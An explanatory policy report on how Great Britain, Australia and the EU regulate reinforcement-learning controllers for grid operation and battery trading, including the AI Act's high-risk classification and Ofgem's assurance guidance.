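# Regulating autonomous learning controllers in electricity grids and energy markets

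## Learning controllers, grids and what certification means

An electricity grid works only while generation matches consumption and every line and transformer stays within its limits. System operators maintain both conditions with the help of a great deal of automatic equipment, and anything that connects to the grid must meet binding technical rules called grid codes. Most of the automatic equipment follows logic that an engineer wrote, but a learning controller follows a policy, which is a rule learned in training that turns what the controller observes into an action. During training, software tries actions, mostly in a simulator, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning (RL) and the score the reward.

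Learning controllers can switch network equipment, hold voltages steady, run batteries and submit market bids. However, regulators wrote most of their rules for devices whose behavior does not change after testing. How badly those rules fit depends on how fast the controller has to act and whether it keeps learning after deployment.

### The layers of grid control

Protection is the fastest layer. Devices called relays measure current and voltage on each line or machine and automatically open a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, typically within a tenth of a second.

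Over the following seconds, generators and batteries correct frequency and voltage. Frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) falls when consumption exceeds generation, so plants that sense a fall raise their output at once. A central program, automatic generation control, then shifts output among plants until frequency and the flows to neighbouring areas are back on schedule. Plants maintain voltage more locally, by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of the power that swings back and forth in each cycle without doing net work. Active power is the part that does the work, and customers pay for it.

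Control-room staff handle dispatch and switching, which take minutes. They watch the grid through remote monitoring systems, run software that tests what would happen if any one element failed, and either tell power plants to change their output or reroute power by switching. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, wrote that staff will not accept a new tool unless they can take manual control when it malfunctions. That condition is reasonable for a tool that acts every five minutes, but people cannot take over within a tenth of a second.

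Markets are the slowest layer, running from a day ahead of delivery to a few minutes before it. A party that delivers more or less than it scheduled settles the difference at the imbalance price.

### How a controller learns

Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, set out the training loop for grids. The simulator presents the state of the grid, such as line loadings, generation, demand and switch positions. The policy picks an action. The simulator works out the new power flows, moves the clock on by five minutes and returns the next state together with a reward. Over many such steps the training algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected total

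V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Many algorithms keep a running estimate of V and correct it slightly after each step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Suppose a battery controller estimates that being half full at 5 p.m. is worth £1,000. It sells some energy for £300 and moves to a state it estimates is worth £900. With γ = 1 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the old estimate rises to £1,000 + 0.1 × (£300 + £900 − £1,000) = £1,020. This calculation doesn't refer to a grid code, so a legal duty shapes the policy only if the designer wrote it into the reward, the training constraints or the list of permitted actions. In an example from *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based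 Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the reward is positive when every voltage is within 5% of its nominal value, negative when any voltage is outside that range, and heavily negative when the grid model breaks down or a voltage is off by more than 20%.

Trial and error on a live grid would risk blackouts, so controllers learn in a simulator, and their policies are fitted to its errors as well as to the grid. Shi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such errors. They trained controllers on models of two test grids, the larger with 200 buses (the nodes where lines, plants and loads connect). Every line in these models had an electrical impedance that was wrong by up to 20%. When they tested the controllers on accurate models, voltage control was still good, but energy losses rose somewhat. This is encouraging, though the study covered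 only incorrect impedance values in an otherwise correct model. A simulator that omits some equipment behaviour altogether is a harder case.

Whether and how a policy changes after training matters just as much to a regulator. A frozen policy does not change in service. It still reacts to new conditions, but a tester who gives it the same inputs next year will get the same outputs, or the same probabilities for each action if it chooses at random. With periodic retraining, a version trained on newer data replaces the policy, and a tester can examine each version before release. A controller that learns in service updates its policy's parameters while it is acting, without a pause for testing, so the version that passed a test may no longer be in use later that day.

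Companies do not always make clear whether their systems learn in service or are retrained periodically. The slide deck *BESS evolution and what the Italian market can learn from the German*, by enspired, a firm that trades on behalf of battery owners, calls the trading platform "self-learning", which could describe either monthly retraining or learning in service.

### What operators have deployed and what they have simulated

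Much of the research has focused on network switching, which reroutes power through existing equipment. Switching costs very little compared with paying plants to change their output, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with seven connected elements allows 55 switching actions, and a large one can have more than 65,000 configurations. In 2019 RTE, the French transmission system operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competition series, and it has published the simulator used in the competitions.

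*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned that simulator into a standard benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks, with realistic operating limits. Its co-authors include staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and the British operator. The controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, through maintenance and, on some grids, random line failures. Its score is the share of the month that passes before the grid collapses. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best standard algorithm scored 0.74 unaided and 0.99 once the researchers added a rule of thumb that leaves the network alone while every line is below 95% of capacity. On grids of 36 and 118 substations, no algorithm in the main comparison scored above 0.29, or about nine days. Adding explicit safety constraints made performance worse. The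 constrained algorithm struggled even on the smallest grid, and it violated the overload limits more severely than algorithms trained without the constraints. These were stock methods with 48 hours of computing time, so the scores probably understate what learning controllers can achieve.

Specialised agents do better, though so far the results are for small grids. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, built one that searches ahead through sequences of actions, like the game-playing program AlphaZero. On the 14-bus grid, it kept the network running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week simulation, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. They left larger grids for later work. Because the average is below 100%, some simulated runs ended in collapse, which a system operator would weigh differently from a researcher.

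In real control rooms, the technology is much less advanced. A survey in *Network Topology Optimisation*, by Great Britain's system operator NESO, found that 13 transmission operators partly used automated switching tools, but only in test environments or as limited support for the control room. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning for switching, and NESO judged the operating processes around RL to be at a very early stage. One vendor's tool in North America had saved $100 million in congestion costs, but it was used as decision support.

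European projects aim at the same advisory role. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes RL assistants that an EU-funded consortium is developing with RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. The software recommends actions, the human operator remains accountable, and a separate module tries to predict when the RL agent will fail. The consortium planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. Jendrian (2026) announced a similar adviser, trained on a public benchmark network, for a September meeting of grid-software developers in Berlin. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, asked operators whether they would switch to proposed network configurations and, if not, why. They then turned the refusals into constraints for the software. Their method assumes that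 solvers still propose configurations no operator would use.

Voltage control has come closer to live use. The 2020 paper *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, China. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and computed an action in under 20 milliseconds. Its developers combined offline training with periodic online training. A large set of numerical studies on actual snapshots of the grid supports the claim that the policy chose well on live data, but does not show that it controlled equipment unattended.

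In the United States, Shi and colleagues used the working grid model of ISO New England, the region's system operator. The model has about 21,000 buses before simplification. They tested a trained controller on ten combinations of outages that it had not been trained on, and it cleared the voltage violations in a single step in all 5,000 test scenarios. The tests were simulated, and the researchers, several of them ISO New England staff, called practical deployment "nascent".

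Autonomous software already trades battery storage commercially at scale, though little of it is demonstrably RL. According to Tesla's *Autobidder* page, the software makes bids and dispatches batteries across more than 30 projects and 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage, using forecasting, machine learning and optimisation. enspired's *Europe’s leading battery optimizer* does list RL among the techniques in a platform that optimises more than 2.2 GWh of live batteries, but the listing does not show how much of any bid an RL policy decides. Other companies keep a human trader between the software and the market. Eurelectric's *ESB battery dispatch optimisation for grid flexibility* describes a tool that combines optimisation with machine-learning forecasts to produce recommendations for traders at the Irish utility ESB.

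### Five kinds of approval

When a company calls its controller "approved", it may mean any of several things.

- An equipment certificate covers a type of product. A certification body tests, say, one model of inverter (the power electronics between a battery and the grid) and finds that it meets listed clauses of a grid code. Owners of that model can then rely on the finding.
- An operational notification covers one plant at one site. The network or system operator issues it after the owner has supplied models and test results, and the plant may then connect or go on running. European operators do this in stages, ending with a final notification.
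- A licence covers a company. An energy regulator permits it to generate or supply electricity, attaches conditions, and can withdraw the permission.
- With a notification to a regulator, the company merely tells the authority what it is doing. EU energy market rules require this for algorithmic trading, in which software decides the terms of orders with little or no human intervention. The authority can ask questions afterwards, but it has approved nothing.
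- In a self-assessment the maker checks its own product against the legal requirements, keeps the documents and declares that the product conforms. The EU AI Act relies on this for AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

Strictly, certification is a formal finding by a named body or the maker that a product meets stated requirements. Equipment certificates and self-assessments meet this definition, but licences and notifications to a regulator do not. An operational notification comes close, but it covers a whole plant rather than a product. A battery owner can hold a licence, have a final operational notification for the site and have notified the regulator of its trading algorithm without anyone outside the company having examined the algorithm's policy.

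### A battery with a single policy

An ordinary grid battery might deliver 50 megawatts (MW) and store 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full output. Evertiq's *EDF, Trinasolar sign long-term UK battery opimisation deals* (2026) covers a 49.9 MW battery in Gloucestershire, due to start commercial operation in March 2027. Energy-Storage.news' *Habitat Energy signs optimisation agreement with Octopus for 50MW/100MWh Texas BESS* describes one in Texas that earns money from both the wholesale market and grid services.

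The software is the hypothetical part. One RL policy sets the battery's bids, active power and reactive power, and the owner retrains it every month on the latest prices and grid data. Many owners would split these jobs between a trading program and a separate plant controller. Combining them makes commercial sense because they compete for the same stored energy and inverters. If the inverters can carry 55 megavolt-amperes, active power P and reactive power Q must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ 55². Discharging at the full 50 MW leaves about 23 megavars of reactive power for voltage support, while discharging at 30 MW leaves about 46. A policy trained to maximize revenue will give up voltage support for sales wherever the reward and constraints allow it.

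The battery meets different rules at each layer:

| Layer | What the policy controls | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (milliseconds) | Nothing directly, but its settings determine the battery's output when a fault strikes | Relay settings agreed with the network company; grid code duty to stay connected through short voltage dips |
| Frequency and voltage (seconds) | Active and reactive power | Grid code requirements on frequency response and reactive range; contract terms for any frequency service the owner has sold |
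| Dispatch and switching (minutes) | Charging and discharging schedule | Duties to follow the system operator's instructions, declare accurate schedules and respect limits on how fast output may change |
| Markets (minutes to a day) | Prices and volumes of bids | Exchange rules on orders; controls on algorithmic trading; the ban on market manipulation; the imbalance price |

With monthly retraining, the battery runs on twelve policies in its first year. The inverters, relays and connection stay the same, so the equipment certificate and operational notification stay on file. But one neural network computes all the outputs, and retraining can shift any of them, even at operating points that the new data barely covered. An update meant to improve evening bids can therefore change how the battery holds its voltage at noon, unless a separate safety layer blocks the change.

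## Great Britain and Australia: existing rules plus guidance

Great Britain has no approval scheme for learning controllers. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, holds companies to the same licences and codes whatever software they run, and has added non-binding guidance on AI. Lawyers call this approach technology-neutral because the law sets what a company must achieve and lets the company choose how.

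### The case for technology-neutral rules

If the grid code requires a battery to stay connected through a short voltage dip, an owner whose battery disconnects has broken the rule, whether a neural network or an engineer's formula was setting its output. The effect on everyone else on the grid is the same, and the owner cannot use the software's faulty learning as an excuse. The owner is also well placed to prevent the failure, having chosen the controller and being able to switch it off. On this view, an AI certificate would only repeat the grid code's existing requirement less directly.

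A certification scheme would also need a legal definition of AI. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) uses the National Cyber Security Centre's definition, which is computer systems that can perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. That is adequate for guidance, but it would be a poor way to decide which systems need a certificate. It could cover automatic generation control, which does work that human dispatchers could do but which nobody proposes to certify as AI. A conventional optimisation program with thousands of hand-written constraints would need no certificate, even though it can also fail in obscure ways.

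Requiring a certificate for each new version would also delay updates. An owner who retrains a policy every month would need twelve certificates a year and would have to wait for each one, even when the new version repaired a known fault. Ofgem's own argument is that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which it considers very difficult for a technology developing this quickly.

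These are good arguments, and they are strongest where mistakes show up quickly, as when a battery delivers less energy than it sold. They are weaker for rare events. A battery may run for years before a severe fault tests its response, so a defect introduced by retraining can stay hidden until then, and a fine imposed after a blackout comes too late to prevent it. British grid regulation relies on outcomes and also on the tests required for an operational notification, but those tests are informative only if the plant keeps behaving as it did when tested.

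Duties on licensees also don't apply to companies without a licence. Generators that export less than 50 MW generally don't need one in Great Britain, so the owner of a 49.9 MW battery like the one in Gloucestershire may never hold one. The connection agreement and the ban on market manipulation still bind that owner. The company that trains the policy may be a contractor, over which the regulator has even less authority. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has consulted on licensing load control, which could partly close this gap.

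### How Ofgem deals with software it calls untestable

In its May 2026 guidance, Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework "appropriate to govern the use of AI". At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with its statement that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Ofgem gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples.

Ofgem reconciles the two by looking at the whole system instead of the policy, treating the AI as one component among hardware, conventional software and people. Because the AI's reliability is so hard to determine, Ofgem expects the surrounding system to contribute much of the overall reliability. Companies should therefore work out how the AI could fail and make sure that something else limits the damage when it does.

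For AI that controls physical equipment, Ofgem suggests functional safety, the engineering discipline behind the international standard IEC 61508. Engineers list the hazards the equipment could create, decide how much each risk must be reduced, and assign that reduction to a safety function they can test. Ofgem also mentions "guardrails" that keep the system in a safe state. On the battery with a single policy, a guardrail might check every command against the inverter limit and the permitted rate of change, and substitute a fixed response for any command that fails.

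A made-up calculation shows both the appeal of this and its limits. Say the policy issues 12 unsafe commands a year and the guardrail misses one in 1,000. Unsafe commands then reach the inverters at a rate of

12 × 0.001 = 0.012 a year,

or about one every 83 years. Nobody had to explain the neural network to get that figure, but somebody did have to know that the policy issues 12 unsafe commands and not 1,200. If retraining raised the number to 1,200, the same guardrail would let one through about every ten months. The calculation also covers only the hazards that the engineers thought to list.

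The guardrail therefore needs monitoring alongside it, which Ofgem also recommends. A company can watch for drift by comparing the AI with something independent of it, such as conventional safety equipment, an AI component of a different design, or a digital twin (a simulation that runs in parallel with the real plant). Ofgem expects drift even if nobody retrains the AI, because equipment ages, signal timing changes, and staff come to trust the software more or less than before.

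Ofgem gives automated control of battery storage as one of its examples, and warns that a malfunction could damage the battery and connected systems or cause cascading shutdowns. It also wants companies to train operators to recognise a malfunction and intervene. This training will help with a bad charging schedule but not with a bad response to a fault.

This is sound engineering advice. It draws on work in fields that have faced the problem longer, including a paper on AI in nuclear applications and a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The weak point is enforcement, since Ofgem describes *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* on its web page as good practice that it encourages the sector to adopt. A company that leaves out the guardrail breaks no rule, although the omission would presumably count against it if it later breached a licence condition.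 For "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, Ofgem lets the company decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. The company is an odd choice to make that decision about cascading failures, since most of the people who lose power will not be its shareholders.

The chapter on governance treats retraining similarly. It calls for "robust change control" and oversight of system modification, but does not specify when a retrained policy counts as a new product that must be reassessed. An owner could run a careful review before each monthly update or only log the version number, and describe either as change control.

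Ofgem worded its guidance more firmly in draft. The December 2024 version, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, referred to "good practice expectations" and opened each main chapter with the heading "Expectation". The trade association Energy UK (2025) objected to prescriptive elements in the good practice and the examples, questioned whether they came from industry experience, and asked Ofgem to restructure the document. In the current version, the chapters open with "Good practice" instead. However, Ofgem's then chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, wrote in the foreword to the first edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), that the regulator had "not ruled out going further", and the second edition also allows for a change of approach if the technology and its outcomes require one.

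### Discussion, testing and assurance

Companies unsure how the rules apply to their AI can go to Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, where a panel of AI and regulatory experts discusses a real or hypothetical use with them. Taking part does not count as authorisation, and the published findings are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises a session on investment and capital allocation, where decisions take months and can easily wait for a person to approve them. Its July 2026 findings begin with the line "AI should support decisions, not make them". The line was not about autonomous control and is not a legal ban on it in Britain. Ofgem's guidance contains no such general rule, and its examples include automated battery control.

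The earlier sessions were no closer to real-time control. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* covers two hypothetical uses, a customer-service chatbot and machine learning for infrastructure planning. Participants wanted human oversight, audit trails and "kill-switches". Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* findings of April 2026 describe the February 2026 session, which considered a generative AI system that would sort old asset records and fill gaps in them. Participants asked for full audit trails and a record of every change the system made, so that engineers could see what it had altered and why. Such records would also suit a retrained controller. A kill switch is less suitable because switching off a battery that is supporting the local voltage can itself cause harm, so a grid controller also needs a tested fallback mode.

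A second tool, the AI technical sandbox, suits learning controllers better. Ofgem decided in its *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, to run the sandbox as a 12-month pilot, planned to start in late autumn 2026. Selected companies will test defined uses of AI on representative data, separately from live systems, and Ofgem intends to publish the lessons by the end of 2027. Many of the 32 consultation responses gave practical advice, including to test whole workflows instead of models alone, to use synthetic data so that companies could try rare scenarios, and to be stricter with uses that are critical to the system. Testing rare scenarios is especially useful for a battery control policy, because a simulator can produce in an afternoon a fault that might not occur on the real grid for ten years.

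As with the Reg Lab, participation in the sandbox does not show that a system complies with the rules or is fit to deploy. Ofgem says the results will inform future decisions but not determine them. Respondents asked for a clear path from the sandbox to real use, and the existing routes mostly work by relaxing rules. Ofgem's separate Energy Regulation Sandbox allows live trials with regulatory flexibility, and the government plans to legislate for an AI Growth Lab that could modify requirements for a limited time. A company can therefore get help with rules that stand in its way, but it has no equivalent way to get a formal finding that its controller is safe.

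Ofgem's work on assurance could eventually supply the content of such a finding. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), ran from 17 June to 12 August. It defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, and it covers system balancing and trading as well as customer service. Ofgem addressed it to almost everyone involved, including licensees, AI developers and consumer groups. The methods it lists include stress testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), independent audits and incident reporting. Ofgem also asks how rigorous assurance should be for safety-critical uses.

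That last point remains open because the sector has not agreed on what counts as enough evidence. Ofgem had heard this in its early discussions, and had also heard that companies had few ways to monitor AI performance in real time. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors likewise saw "no shared understanding" of good AI assurance in the energy sector, and some of the organisations it heard from were still trying to find out where they used AI.

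Ofgem has since moved to a formal consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, in which it proposes to introduce good practice guidance. The guidance would not bind anyone by itself, and in the call for input Ofgem had already ruled out proposing new legal or regulatory requirements. Lenders, insurers and network companies may still begin to ask for the evidence that Ofgem describes, and a company that ignored the guidance would have more to explain after an incident. But an owner could decline to follow it and continue operating.

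### The government's doubts and the Yu review

Four months after Ofgem called the framework appropriate, the UK government published a more critical assessment. In *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the energy department lists regulation among six barriers to adoption and says that many frameworks "were designed for static, deterministic systems rather than adaptive AI models". The department is partly worried that unclear rules make companies too cautious to use mature technology.

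The two positions are partly compatible. Ofgem may be right that licence duties are broad enough to cover a learning controller, and the government may be right that the procedures for checking compliance are designed for equipment that does not change. If both are right, the solution is to change the procedures, which governance advice to companies does not do.

The government gives an example that closely resembles the battery case. A routine model update "might subtly shift how storage is dispatched across a region", without any single visible decision for a regulator to examine. This makes it harder to rely on the usual practice of testing equipment and then deploying it. The example comes from a deliberately extreme scenario in which the energy system largely runs itself, which the government does not present as a forecast. However, an owner could already retrain a single battery's controller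 every month using today's methods.

For critical roles, the government raises staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. In shadow operation, the software computes its decisions but controls nothing, while engineers compare its choices with what the existing system did. This would give a network company far better evidence about ordinary conditions than a single test on commissioning day, but little about severe faults unless one occurred during the trial. The government also notes the need for fallback to less autonomous modes and asks how to assure a system of many interacting controllers. These are topics for discussion in a call for evidence, which closed on 6 November 2026, and impose no duty on anyone.

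On the same day in September, the government published an independent review of AI in electricity networks by Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy. The review's terms of reference, in the UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), had mentioned "the prospect of autonomous grids". By June, Yu had gathered more than 80 survey responses and over 40 expert interviews, according to her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute that contributed, lists certification, testing environments and assurance among the topics under discussion.

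The review, *The Grid We Need Now*, makes recommendations in four areas. The summary of Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* describes one of them as "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy", which implies that Britain does not have clear governance yet. That is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Ofgem's statement, though Ofgem limited the statement to its current understanding and wrote the guidance for current AI capabilities.

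Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that Yu also wants continuing assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036, instead of preparation for fixed worst cases. This could lower costs without lowering reliability. The safe operating limits that controllers must comply with could then change with the estimated risk, so passing a test against fixed limits would be weaker evidence of a controller's safety than it is today. Yu's proposed national centre for testing AI tools and introducing them across the network would be well placed to develop a better test.

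The government has not yet committed to any of this. It intends to respond mainly through an AI for Clean Energy Strategy. In its white paper *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?*, the technology trade association techUK had expected the strategy in autumn 2026, but energy minister Martin McCluskey (2026) said in his speech launching the vision document that it would be published "next year", meaning 2027. The government also plans to revise the strategy repeatedly as evidence accumulates, so the first edition may not settle how regulators should treat retraining.

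### Australia's duties on market participants

In Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the eastern and southern states, the Australian Energy Market Commission makes the National Electricity Rules, the Australian Energy Regulator enforces them, and the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market and the power system. The rules put detailed duties on each registered participant. For example, the owner of a large battery must agree performance standards before connecting and keep meeting them afterwards. Each participant is also responsible for its bids, whether a trader or an algorithm wrote them.

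A case about the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia, shows how such duties work. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered the company behind it to pay A$900,000 because, for several months in 2019, the battery could not deliver frequency services that the company had offered to the market. The court did not need an AI certificate to find a breach, which supports the argument for technology-neutral rules. But the shortfall came to light only after a power station in Queensland tripped and the battery's response was too weak, and until then the company was being paid for a service that the battery could not fully provide.

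Such rules cover learning controllers by default, like any other control system. In practice, this puts Australia close to the British position, though through specific duties rather than general guidance on AI. This does not mean that the three Australian bodies consider those duties adequate for a controller whose policy changes after its connection test.

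## The European Union: a legal regime for high-risk AI

The European Union applies its energy rules to learning controllers and has added a separate law on AI. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers the whole economy and places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include some software for electricity supply, and from 2 December 2027 its makers will have to assess it before anyone uses it.

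### Why learned software might need its own rules

The argument for a separate regime is that learned software can fail in ways that ordinary equipment tests miss. If an inverter follows an engineer's formula and responds correctly to voltage dips of 20% and 40%, anyone who has read the formula can work out what it will do at 30%. With a neural network, correct responses at 20% and 40% don't guarantee a correct response at 30%, because training may have fitted the network well to some conditions and badly to similar ones. If the owner of a network that bids in an energy market retrains it on recent prices, it learns partly from prices that its own bids helped to set.

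A grid code limits what a plant does at its connection point, so passing the code's tests reveals little about a learning controller's training data, its reward or the conditions in which its policy becomes unreliable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI. It describes the Act as a complement to product safety law that covers these risks without repeating what that law already covers.

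This approach would address two weaknesses of the British one. It requires evidence before a severe fault occurs, and it puts the main duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A contractor that trains control policies for batteries would be a provider even if it held no energy licence.

However, an assessment before use is limited by the available tests. If Ofgem is right that nobody can test AI fully, some defects will go undetected, which is why the Act also imposes duties that continue after deployment.

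### Which electricity systems are high-risk

Article 6(2) classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components used in managing and operating several kinds of infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. Whether a learning controller is high-risk under this article therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "safety component", which the July amendments changed.

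A component now qualifies if the provider intends it to protect people or property from harm, or to limit that harm, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar functions, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider decides what its product is for, so it has some control over the first test, but much less over the second, which depends on what happens when the product fails.

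The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the list. It published them in May, before the new definition became law, and consulted on them until 23 July. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* gave the end of 2026 as the expected date of the final version, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

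The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the draft's test for infrastructure. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Software that adjusted relay settings could count as supervising such a system. Software that only informs staff or reduces costs would not qualify.

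The draft also counts a system as high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments give to important suppliers under a separate directive on resilience. The same controller could then be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one. A utility need not tell its software supplier that it has this status and can instead require compliance in the contract. Annex III has no such condition, so a court might not accept it.

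Article 6(3) lets providers exempt systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but this exemption is of little use for grid control. The European Commission does not consider software preparatory if it makes a specific recommendation on the case, even if a person makes the decision.

### The Commission's electricity examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies the draft test to particular products.

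| Example | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter | Yes | Direct physical protection |
| Anomaly detection in grid data that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Link to critical functions |
| Anomaly detection in grid data that an operator checks | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
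| Warnings of impending outages | No | One precaution among several |
| Demand forecasts | No | Other systems handle core safety functions |
| Supervised forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are almost the same software. Both find unusual patterns in data from a working grid and leave the decision to people. The distinction seems to be purpose, since one product supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, while the other helps operators more generally. The operator's check can't be the distinction, because the European Commission's draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". If purpose decides the classification, a provider might change it by rewriting the product description. The Commission tries to prevent this by also looking at sales material and technical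 documents, and a disclaimer does not help a provider that promotes the high-risk use elsewhere.

The reasoning on outage warnings is also weak. The Commission points out that a false alarm does not cause an outage, but it does not discuss a missed warning, which could let one happen. Yet missed detection is why it classes software that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk. For imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts that an error could affect grid stability and cause supply problems, but still finds no direct link to harm. The amended Act does not require the danger to be direct, so this example may need to be reconsidered.

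None of the electricity examples sends commands to grid equipment, so there is no close precedent for a controller that does. In road traffic, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. By analogy, a controller that opens circuit breakers or sets voltages would be high-risk.

Recital 55 of the Act supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission's bridge detector, which it compares to an emergency button, fits this description, but voltage control does not, because a grid can't run without it. Read literally, the recital would mean that the controllers a grid depends on most would not count as safety components. That would be a strange result, and recitals explain the law without overriding its articles,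 so the second half of the new definition should prevail. One example of an acting controller in the final guidelines would remove much of the doubt.

### Applying the test to the battery

Suppose the battery with a single policy is in an EU country. Its policy is clearly an AI system under the AI Act, which covers software that infers from its inputs how to generate decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

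The classification also depends on who owns the battery. Governments can name critical entities among providers of essential services, including energy storage, but they may well not name a company with one 50 MW battery. In that case, the Commission's draft leaves both bidding and voltage control outside the high-risk class, however dangerous a malfunction might be. The rest of the test matters only if the owner is a critical entity or a court rejects the requirement that it be one.

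Bidding is the easier half to classify. Its purpose is revenue, which is a form of performance optimisation, and a bad bid usually costs money without endangering anyone. A bad bid could leave the system short of energy, but the Commission treats imbalance forecasts, which can have a similar effect, as out of scope. EU energy trading rules apply instead.

Voltage control is harder to place. If the provider sells it as a way to keep equipment within safe voltage limits, it has a safety purpose. If the provider sells it as a paid reactive power service, the classification depends on what a malfunction could do, and that varies with location. At 30 MW of discharge, a policy that swung from supplying the available 46 megavars to absorbing them would change reactive power by 92 megavars. As a rule of thumb, the resulting fractional change in voltage is

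ΔV/V ≈ ΔQ / S

where ΔQ is the change in reactive power and S is the short-circuit power, a measure of how strongly the surrounding grid holds its voltage. If S is 3,000 megavolt-amperes, the voltage moves by about 3%. At a remote connection with an S of 600, it moves by about 15%, enough to damage equipment or make other plants disconnect. The same software could therefore be harmless at one site and a safety component at another.

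The owner would reply that relays disconnect the battery before the voltage does any harm. The Commission's example of demand forecasts supports this argument, since other systems also handle core safety there. The argument is reasonable for a single battery, although disconnecting it removes 30 MW from the grid at a bad moment. It is less convincing if many batteries run the same policy.

If the voltage function is high-risk, the bidding function is too, because a single neural network does both jobs. The European Commission would assess linked components as one system, to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product. If the owner used a separate trading program and plant controller, it would have to show that the two were genuinely separable, which is difficult when the trading program's sales determine how much inverter capacity the controller has left.

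### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 of the Act requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, and tests the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. For the battery, a threshold might be that the policy mishandles fewer than one in 10,000 simulated faults. To support that with 95% confidence, the provider needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, because

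(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A policy that failed at exactly the threshold rate would have only a 5% chance of passing all the tests. A simulator can run that many tests every month, but the result holds only for faults like the simulated ones.

Article 12 requires the system to automatically record events that help to identify risks and modifications, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for a battery whose controller is retrained monthly. A severe fault in December could expose a defect that entered the policy in March, and the March logs might be gone by then.

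Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For the battery, a safe stop could mean handing voltage control to a fixed formula instead of switching off. Where control is too fast for people to step in, they can oversee it only by setting limits in advance and reviewing what happened.

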